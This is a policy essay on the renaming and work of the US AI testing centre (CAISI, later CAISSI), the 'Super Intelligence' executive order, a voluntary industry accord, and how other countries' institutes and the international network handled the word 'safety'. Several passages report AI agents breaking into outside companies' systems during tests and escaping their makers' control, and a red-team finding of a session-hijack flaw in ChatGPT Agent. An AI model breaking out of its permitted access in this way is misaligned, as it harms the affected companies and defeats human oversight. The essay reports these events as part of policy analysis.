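The comparison calls for some caution. Anyone who downloads an open model can train it to stop refusing, so the gap in resistance to jailbreaks matters less than it seems. The centre also had an interest in the result. Lutnick had told it to secure American dominance of international standards, and he presented its findings as proof that American AI was already dominant. The numbers could still be right, but people abroad would have more reason to trust them if the centre published equally unflattering ones about American models.

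Testing Chinese models became a regular part of the centre's work. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to NIST. The agency's publications list also has entries on GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two models from the Chinese company Z.ai, the second of which came out on 14 August (NIST). The British institute also tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and the two institutes continued to do some of their testing jointly.

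### Agreements with American companies

The institute's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued under the new name. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI's testers had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that operates a computer for the user. An attacker who combined them could, in some circumstances, take over the session and act as the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

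In May 2026 the centre extended its agreements, and Google, Microsoft and xAI promised it early access to their models. According to NIST (2026), developers frequently hand over versions with "reduced or removed safeguards". Testers can then measure what a model is able to do, including tasks it would normally refuse. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings. Experts from other parts of the government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group on AI and national security that the institute founded in November 2024, under Biden, and still convenes.

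On this evidence, testing grew after the renaming. The centre had access to more companies in 2026 than in 2024, and to versions of their models that the public never sees. Access still depended on the companies' consent.

Outside organisations also contributed. On 28 October 2026 the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark that helps agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the company's first benchmark under its partnership with the centre. Chemical weapons had been on the institute's list since 2023 and remained on it under the institute's third name.

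### The consortium and the end of public reports

The institute's consortium of outside companies and organisations kept "safety" in its name for eleven months after the institute itself had dropped the word. In May 2026 NIST renamed the group the Artificial Intelligence Consortium. According to The National, NIST said that the new name reflected "newly expanded goals" such as innovation and adoption, and that the change would help carry out Trump's action plan. Six task groups were to work on measuring and evaluating AI, and the consortium would continue "some of its previous work".

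The delay suggests that the administration had no rule against the word "safety", since someone would probably have applied such a rule to the consortium in June 2025. NIST even kept the word in the consortium's title for fourteen months after removing it from the terms for members.

A more important change followed in June, when the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading AI models. Hsiao (2026) described the order in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, an article for the technology news service DIGITIMES that credited the *Wall Street Journal* and its unnamed sources. Before then, anyone could read the institute's findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or OpenAI's o1.

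It is less clear to what extent the centre has stopped publishing. The Associated Press wrote in November that it "has stopped publishing its research" (ABC News). But NIST's own list includes the entry on GLM-5.3, which must date from after mid-August, and two documents that bear the centre's newest name and therefore date from the autumn. One is a draft guide to measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model adds to a person's ability to do something, such as make a weapon. It is open for public comment until 22 February 2027. The other gives advice on handling incidents while companies train and evaluate their models (NIST).

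The most likely way to reconcile the two is that the halt covers the results of tests on American frontier models, while guidance and reports on Chinese models continue. There may be a good reason to withhold the American results, since a detailed account of which model is best at breaking into computers is of some use to criminals, and by 2026 models were very good at it. But the British institute still publishes such findings, and secrecy also spares American companies embarrassment.

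The guide on incidents covers what to do when something goes wrong during training or testing. Such guidance is chiefly useful if models can cause trouble before release, and in 2026 several did, including some that broke into outside companies' systems during tests. Lutnick had told the centre in 2025 to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", which at the time seemed to exclude loss of control. The 2026 incidents made that risk demonstrable, so the centre could work on it without any change to its instructions.

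Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and there is little sign that the Commerce Department answered. In October, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, complained that the department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026). Her complaint concerned the whole department rather than the centre, and she gave Lutnick until 6 November to respond.

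### Ten million dollars and an empty chair

The centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press. Haley Stevens had called $10 million too little when she and her colleagues debated the institute in 2024. The largest American AI companies have become much larger since then, and the centre now has to test more of them, as well as their Chinese rivals.

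Republicans in Congress agree that this is not enough. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill that would give the centre a basis in law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that figure "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount (Roll Call). He also withdrew a proposal to remove a limit on the number of technical experts the centre could hire. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, said he supported a higher figure but did not want it to endanger the bill. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money.

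An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money. Even so, it would be odd for a Republican sponsor to ask for ten times the centre's budget if his party had meant to underfund it. The budget was also already low under Biden, so the new name did not cause that.

The centre's leadership, like its finances, was unstable. After the White House removed Collin Burns in April 2026, Chris Fall ran the centre for three months and resigned in July. A Commerce official told Axios that the department had always meant Fall's appointment to be temporary, though nobody seems to have said so in April. Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean who had become NIST's director on 30 June, took over as acting head while remaining NIST's director. The department expected to announce a permanent director "in the coming weeks". By early November it had still not done so,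 and other staff had left.

Such turnover does more harm to an institute that depends on voluntary cooperation than to most others, because a company sends its unreleased model, sometimes with the safeguards removed, to people it has learned to trust. Each new head also has to rebuild relations with the rest of the government, and in 2026 more powerful officials were taking an interest in the centre's subject.

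### Who decides about frontier models

In June 2026 Lutnick signed a letter that imposed export controls on Anthropic, and the company took its newest models, Fable and Mythos, offline. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* called the result in effect a licensing regime that might extend to other laboratories. Lutnick, who a year earlier had complained about "regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security", was now using a national security power to decide whether an American company could offer its models.

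The episode began when Amazon contacted the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, with safety concerns about Anthropic's models. Fall was holding technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick negotiated access to advanced models at the G7 summit. The centre had a part, but cabinet members and White House aides made the decisions, and they were quarrelling among themselves about who should lead.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that in the autumn the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect people who still work there, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement. Critics feared that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that closeness to the president might bring the centre influence and money.

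Staff with a direct line to the White House can warn it sooner, and a president who takes an interest can find more than $10 million for the centre. But the centre no longer publishes its results on leading models, so nobody outside can check whether its findings reach the White House unchanged. An informal line to the White House would be much less worrying if those reports were still published.

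The legal protection for its scientists has weakened too. In August 2026 the Commerce Department removed explicit prohibitions on political interference from its policy on scientific integrity, according to a letter to Lutnick from Senator Wyden's office (2026). Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, was mainly concerned about the census and economic statistics, but he listed NIST among the bodies at risk. American staff would find it harder to give a warning like the one the British institute's directors gave the prime minister in November, when they said in a public letter that current safety techniques might not be adequate.

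The new name caused none of this. The centre published freely for much of the year after it dropped the word "safety", and only at the end of that year could it no longer speak publicly. In May 2026 it had more companies to test, and more to test them for, than before the renaming. By November its most important results were secret. The cause was a set of White House decisions about secrecy and control, which could have been made about an institute with any name.

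### From "artificial" to "super"

The centre's second change of name had a simpler history, most of it in Trump's public remarks. In July 2025, at the launch of the AI Action Plan, he said of artificial intelligence, "I don't like anything that's artificial", and called the technology "pure genius". At the time, Hendrix took this for one of the president's improvised remarks (*Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, 2026). In December Trump tried "supreme intelligence". On 19 September 2026 he asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose among "superior", "extreme" and "supreme".

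Three days later he told the United Nations General Assembly that all American documents would use "Super Intelligence", or SI. "Let's see if I have any power," he added. The State Department told its diplomats to change their documents and speeches. On 29 September he signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), which makes the new term official across the executive branch. Agencies "will not acknowledge" the old term where the order applies.

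Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, pointed out that the order changes little. The order defines "super intelligence" as whatever the law already calls AI, exempts existing rules, contracts and grants, and applies only as far as the law allows. It gives Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress. The only consultation the order cites is an online poll in which 65% of more than 50,000 votes favoured "super" over "superior".

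NIST complied quickly. Its general page on AI is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), and staff last changed it on 30 September, the day after the order. The AI Risk Management Framework, listed on the same page, kept its name. The consortium's new title, which NIST had chosen in May, had contained the forbidden words for four months.

CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Replacing one word would have spoiled the initials, so officials rearranged the whole name. The new abbreviation differs from the old one by a single letter, and the "AI" in it now stands for "Advancing Innovation".

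The mandate did not change. In June 2025 the centre was to help with "harnessing and securing the potential of commercial AI systems" (NIST, 2025). The official page under the new name has the same sentence with "SI" in place of "AI" (NIST).

This second renaming is a useful comparison because nobody doubts that the president had a word removed because he disliked it, as he had said repeatedly. Safety had nothing to do with it. When a name changes only because someone dislikes it, the text of the mandate stays the same. The June 2025 renaming came with new duties and the loss of old ones, so it was more than a matter of taste, whatever the motive of the person who took out "Safety" at the last moment.

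The two changes also differ in reach. Trump's dislike of "artificial" became a rule for the whole executive branch, through an order, a fact sheet and instructions to diplomats. Officials soon enforced it. On 13 November, after a failure grounded flights across the country, a reporter asked the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, whether AI might be responsible. "We call it 'SI' around here, remember," he replied, possibly as a joke. There is no comparable order against "safety", which officials removed from one title after another over more than a year but left in others.

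The new term is also awkward for anyone trying to distance themselves from effective altruists. "Superintelligence" was already the usual word for AI far beyond human ability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made it famous with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, about how such a system might escape human control, and many effective altruists came to the subject through the book. Trump adopted the word for the whole government in the same month that his Defense Department was attacking the movement by name. He liked how the word sounded, and its association with the movement evidently did not prevent its official use.

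Some of the administration's allies have taken the older meaning seriously. The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, renamed its AI programme in November. Hammond explained in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* that AI covers everything down to spam filters, whereas Super Intelligence means persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts in several ways and may soon surpass people in every field of thought. Such agents are close to what worried the people at Bletchley Park, but the order's definition of Super Intelligence is broader and includes spam filters.

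### A safety pact in the same month

On the day he signed the order, Trump also signed an agreement about the risks of AI with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported the order and the agreement as separate documents. The signatories met at the White House after reports that AI systems had escaped their makers' control.

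The companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent auditor to check that they worked, and a committee of each company's board to read the audit reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised it before. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) also lists protections against AI systems getting into places they should not be, which was the problem that summer. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and planned a board of about ten people to oversee it.

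The text says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", a suggestion that would have been out of place in Vance's Paris speech. Yet a few hours earlier Trump had promised that the government would not limit the technology or support calls for "guardrails". He praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing" and told reporters they would be "policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*.

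The passages that Rugaber and colleagues quote refer to controls, audits and committees rather than "safety". Both critical and uncritical journalists supplied that word. Bolt (2026) used it as praise in *President Trump Just Secured a Major AI Safety Accord*, published in the conservative outlet Townhall. The Associated Press called the renamed institute "the US center for AI safety" in a headline seventeen months after the word was dropped from its name. Readers apparently find "safety" the plainest description of what such a body does.

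The administration avoided the word but had been returning to the subject since the spring. In May Trump called off an executive order on AI safety for fear of inhibiting growth, and by early June the White House was seeking access to frontier models under a new "security" initiative, according to headlines in DIGITIMES. In the autumn he set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, which Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* connects with his order on terminology. He also asked his council of science advisers, which David Sacks co-chairs, for a report on the risks.

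They came back because AI agents had broken into real companies by September 2026, and a government could no longer dismiss the danger as speculative. Officials who had rejected "safety" as a name for censorship or needless rules could worry about the break-ins without changing their minds about either. This counts against the idea that they had considered the whole subject discredited, though a government under public pressure may also sign a pact it does not much believe in.

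The accord is weaker than its admirers' language suggests. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned "so much faith in self-policing", and Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard thought that only liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the harm. Amodei, who signed the accord, said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

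Rishi Sunak had founded the first safety institute so that companies would not be left to judge the safety of their own models. The American accord leaves most of that judgment to the companies and to auditors they choose as partners. Published accounts of the accord mention no role for CAISSI, although the centre had spent nearly three years learning to test these companies' models. In November the Associated Press found that the administration had still not said how it would check whether the companies kept their promises.

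## Institutes that kept the word safety and an international network that dropped it

Britain and the United States founded the first two AI safety institutes, and they are the only governments known to have removed "safety" from an institute's name. Their two cases alone don't show whether the word had become a liability everywhere or only in those two countries. Several other governments offer a small but useful comparison, because they had copied the British model, including the name, and from January 2025 had to deal with the same American administration.

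### Names that stayed

| Country or body | Founded | Name then | Name now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | AI Safety Institute | No known change |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Singapore AI Safety Institute | Same in July 2026 |
| Canada | November 2024 | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Same in October 2026 |
| South Korea | November 2024 | AI Safety Institute | No known change |
| India | Announced January 2025 | IndiaAI Safety Institute | No known change |
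| China | February 2025 | China AI Safety and Development Association | No known change |
| Australia | Announced November 2025 | Australian AI Safety Institute | No known change |
| International network | November 2024 | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |

The evidence is strongest for Canada and Singapore. When Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, visited London in October 2026, the two governments promised more cooperation between "the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute" (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026)). In July 2026, the British institute had credited articles to its Singaporean and Canadian counterparts under their original names (AISI's *International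 evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026)). For the other countries, the only evidence is that no change has been reported, and foreigners could easily miss a change made in Japanese or Korean.

Of the national institutes in Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, India and Australia, only Australia's clearly dates from after the Paris summit. India's technology minister announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute on 30 January 2025, eleven days before the summit opened. The Australian government announced its institute in late November 2025, nine months after Vance's speech in Paris. About a week later, the international network to which Australia belongs dropped "safety" from its name.

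Australia may not have given the name much thought. It had signed the Seoul statement on AI safety science eighteen months earlier and was late to found an institute like those other signatories already had. A British minister told Parliament that similar institutes had been created around the world "in UK AISI's image", according to Parallel Parliament. Australia copied the original name after the British had dropped it. Even so, Australia is an English-speaking ally of the United States, and it evidently saw no great danger in using the word "safety" at the end of 2025.

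One explanation for the British and American renamings is that governments wanted to please Trump. But Canada, Japan and South Korea had at least as much to fear from his tariffs in 2025 as Britain did, and none of them is known to have renamed its institute, so a wish to please him was evidently not enough by itself. The British institute's name may have mattered more, though, because the institute was better known in Washington and worked more closely with its American counterpart.

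South Korea seems to be a counterexample to the idea that new governments rename what they inherit. South Koreans elected a president from the opposition on 3 June 2025, the same day that Lutnick announced CAISI, and the new government is not known to have changed the name of the country's AI safety institute. This is only one case, but governments inherit a great many bodies and leave most of their names alone.

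Around the time of the Paris summit, a group of Chinese research institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to the institutes. Its English name includes "safety", a word Britain dropped from its own institute's name at about the same time. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) regard the association as a victory for people in China who had long warned about catastrophic risks from AI. They also expect tension between its work abroad and the priority that Chinese leaders give to economic growth.

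The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the founders could have used either in English. They wanted to talk to foreign safety institutes, which still called themselves "safety" institutes in February 2025.

### How the network lost the word

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes was a year old when its members met in San Diego in early December 2025, alongside the research conference NeurIPS. Hersey and Yoo (2025) reported its new name on 8 December in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, having seen a draft document that attributed the change to a "re-focus" of the group's priorities. The British government confirmed the name the next day in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, and also attributed the change to a "re-focus".

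No published account identifies the member that proposed the new name or any member that objected. The announcement quotes only British officials. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, wanted to "make trust the foundation of progress", and Adam Beaumont, the British institute's interim director, said that evaluation had to be global because AI systems were. Neither explained why the network had dropped the word "safety". The announcement justifies the network's work by its benefits for trust and adoption, and does not contain the word "risk".

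"Re-focus" was a fair description of the change, whatever caused it. A year earlier, in a mission statement published by the Government of Canada, the members aimed "to advance AI safety", to help people understand the risks of advanced systems and to suggest solutions that would minimise harm. The British announcement includes the aim of shared scientific understanding but not the solutions. The network also covered more subjects at first. According to NIST's fact sheet on the launch, members and funders committed more than $11 million to research on the risks of synthetic content. Four months after the launch, the Trump administration cut that subject from NIST's terms for its partners.

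The old name had also never fitted the membership well, which gave members a practical reason to change it. Only about half of the ten members had a body called an AI safety institute. The AI Office represented the EU and INESIA represented France, and by December 2025 Britain and the United States had renamed their institutes. That explains why members might drop the phrase "of AI Safety Institutes", but not why they stopped naming safety as their subject, since a network "for AI safety and security" would have covered everybody.

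American participation is the most likely reason the network dropped the word "safety", although no member has said so. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting. Its parent department had spent the year removing "safety" from titles and terms of membership, and American officials would have found it awkward to keep attending a network of safety institutes. "Measurement" was a comfortable replacement because measurement is NIST's purpose. The administration was leaving many other international bodies at the time, and the German Marshall Fund counts the decision to stay in the network among the administration's few contributions to AI safety.

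British and American officials have also described the network's past differently. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a post from early 2026, introduced it as "formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes", and the British institute did so again in July. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) left out the old name. It also credited the network's founding in November 2024 to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a name that did not exist until the following June. According to the same release, CAISI takes part in order to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

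It is less clear whether the Americans demanded the change or the other members offered it to keep them in the network. The American institute had been the network's first chair, and Britain took over as coordinator in San Diego. A government determined to steer the network would probably have kept the lead, so the handover suggests that the others offered the change. But NIST promised to "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there, and the Americans, as hosts, had plenty of influence without a title. Britain may also have had its own reasons for wanting the change, since it had been the first to drop the word "safety" from its institute's name.

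The members have kept working together under the new name. According to AISI, they agreed that evaluators should state what a test is for, make it repeatable, report how uncertain the results are and check whether safeguards hold in different languages. They left open whether a test should start from a "risk model", a theory of how what it measures could lead to real-world harm. This would have been an odd question for a network devoted to safety to leave unsettled, but the discussion also included companies, and some attendees were only pointing out that many public benchmarks do not measure risk.

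In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and finished their first guidance for outside evaluators. AISI reports that Canada's institute argued for being as open as possible about test methods, except about details that could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer. That exception shows the members were still testing for dangerous abilities.

### New Delhi

India hosted the fourth summit in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit. At an event recorded in the Stimson Center's *Democratizing AI*, a speaker for the hosts explained the name by saying that the earlier meetings had "laid really important groundwork by focusing on safety, ethics, and collaborative action", and that India now wanted to move "from commitments to outcomes". Anne Bouverot had given much the same reason for the French title in 2024. Both hosts said it was time for something more practical, and neither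 criticized safety as a subject.

Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes a shift away from "AI safety" as the organising theme and towards the spread of AI and its use in development. The leaders' declaration reflects this shift. The full text, published in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), is about 915 words long and does not contain the word "safety". The word's frequency, which had halved in Paris to 5.0 per 1,000 words, fell to 0.

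By the same method, the rate for "risk" also fell to 0, from 1.3 per 1,000 words in Paris. "Innovation" appears four times (4.4), the same rate as in Seoul, and "adoption" appears six times. "Security" appears twice (2.2), in a section headed "Secure and Trusted AI", where the signatories recognise "the importance of security in AI systems". This was the first time that leaders at these summits had applied the word to AI in their main text, a year after Kyle put it in the British institute's name.

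The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft circulated to EU delegations on 10 February, does not contain the word "safety", so the drafters had left it out before the summit began. That draft was already a revision, and an earlier version may have included the word.

Eighty-seven countries endorsed the declaration, as did the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Other counts run from 88 in The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) to 91 in Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, probably because some endorsements came late. The United States and Britain, which had refused to sign in Paris, both endorsed it. So did China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel, which suggests how little it demanded. The word "voluntary" appears in the text ten times. Brookings takes the American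 endorsement as a sign that Washington may accept cooperation of this kind while still opposing formal global governance.

The New Delhi declaration also lacks nearly all the wording that the Americans had reportedly disliked in Paris. "Open" occurs only in "open-source", and "inclusive", "transparent", "sustainable" and the United Nations do not appear at all. These omissions are surprising, because The Week summarised the host's aims as growth, "social inclusion and sustainability", and India had signed the Paris statement, which had "inclusive" and "sustainable" in its title. India is unlikely to have avoided both terms without a reason, and an obvious one is that it wanted an American signature. If so, it may have left out "safety" for the same reason. But safety had little place in India's own programme anyway, and no drafting history has come out that would show which explanation is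 right.

Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, thought he was winning the argument. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, recalled that Vance had tried in Paris to refocus the conversation "from safety to opportunity". Kratsios promoted AI adoption and warned against bureaucracy and centralised control, according to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* by IAPS, a Washington think tank on AI policy. China still called for more cooperation on governance, but less prominently than in Paris.

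As in Paris, people could discuss safety in meetings around the summit, but the leaders signed a text about other things. Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* summarises a session of the same name in which Stuart Russell argued that harms from AI cross borders and need coordinated governance. Participants proposed public reporting of incidents and an international centre to respond to them.

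### Everywhere, or wherever Washington was in the room

The word "safety" remained usable in some countries. Canada and Singapore kept it, Australia chose it, and France returned to it after its government had spent 2024 explaining why a summit should not be about safety. On 9 November 2026 Macron's office published the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), in which governments and companies commit themselves to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. Canada, Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands joined France, along with ten companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral (Nichols, 2026, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). The companies agreed to allow some independent testing and to shut systems down when things go wrong.

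Pressure from Washington is a better explanation. The United States belonged to the network, which dropped "safety" from its name. It endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which does not contain the word, but refused to sign the 2025 Paris statement, which uses it four times. By 10 November 2026 it had not signed the Paris Call either. The national institutes, which the United States does not control, kept their names. This is what one would expect if other governments dropped "safety" only where they needed American agreement.

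Canada's partnership with Britain complicates the comparison. The two countries announced it in May 2024 under the name "Science of AI Safety" and renewed it in October 2026 under the name "AI security". The United States was not a party. Canada apparently deferred to British usage in the joint project but kept "safety" in the name of its own institute. Britain could therefore influence its partners' vocabulary too, and since Britain and the United States both belong to the network, the comparison cannot fully separate their influence there. The American absence from the Paris Call also does not prove anything about the word "safety", because the signatories also call for a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework", which the Trump administration had reason to avoid under any title.

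The cases are few and not independent, because most of these governments copied one another's institutes and meet in the same network. The Paris Call also came after a summer in which AI agents broke into real companies, and those break-ins may have revived the word "safety" for reasons unrelated to Washington.

A change from "safety" to "security" can be hard to see in French, because "sécurité" can mean either. The French title of the Call, the Élysée's *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), uses "sécurité" for the English "safety and security", while the British institute translates the same word in INESIA's name as "Security". Canada also publishes in French, where the move from a "safety" partnership to a "security" one need not change the noun. The change would be just as hard to see in Chinese.

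Inertia is the most serious difficulty with treating a kept name as a sign of what officials prefer. A new name requires new agreements, websites and sometimes legislation, and a small institute that nobody attacks has no reason to make these changes. The names of the Japanese and Singaporean institutes are therefore weak evidence that officials there like the word "safety", and better evidence that nobody with power over the institutes disliked it enough to change it, as people in London and Washington did. Australia's choice is stronger evidence of preference, because its government was naming a new body and could have chosen another name just as easily.
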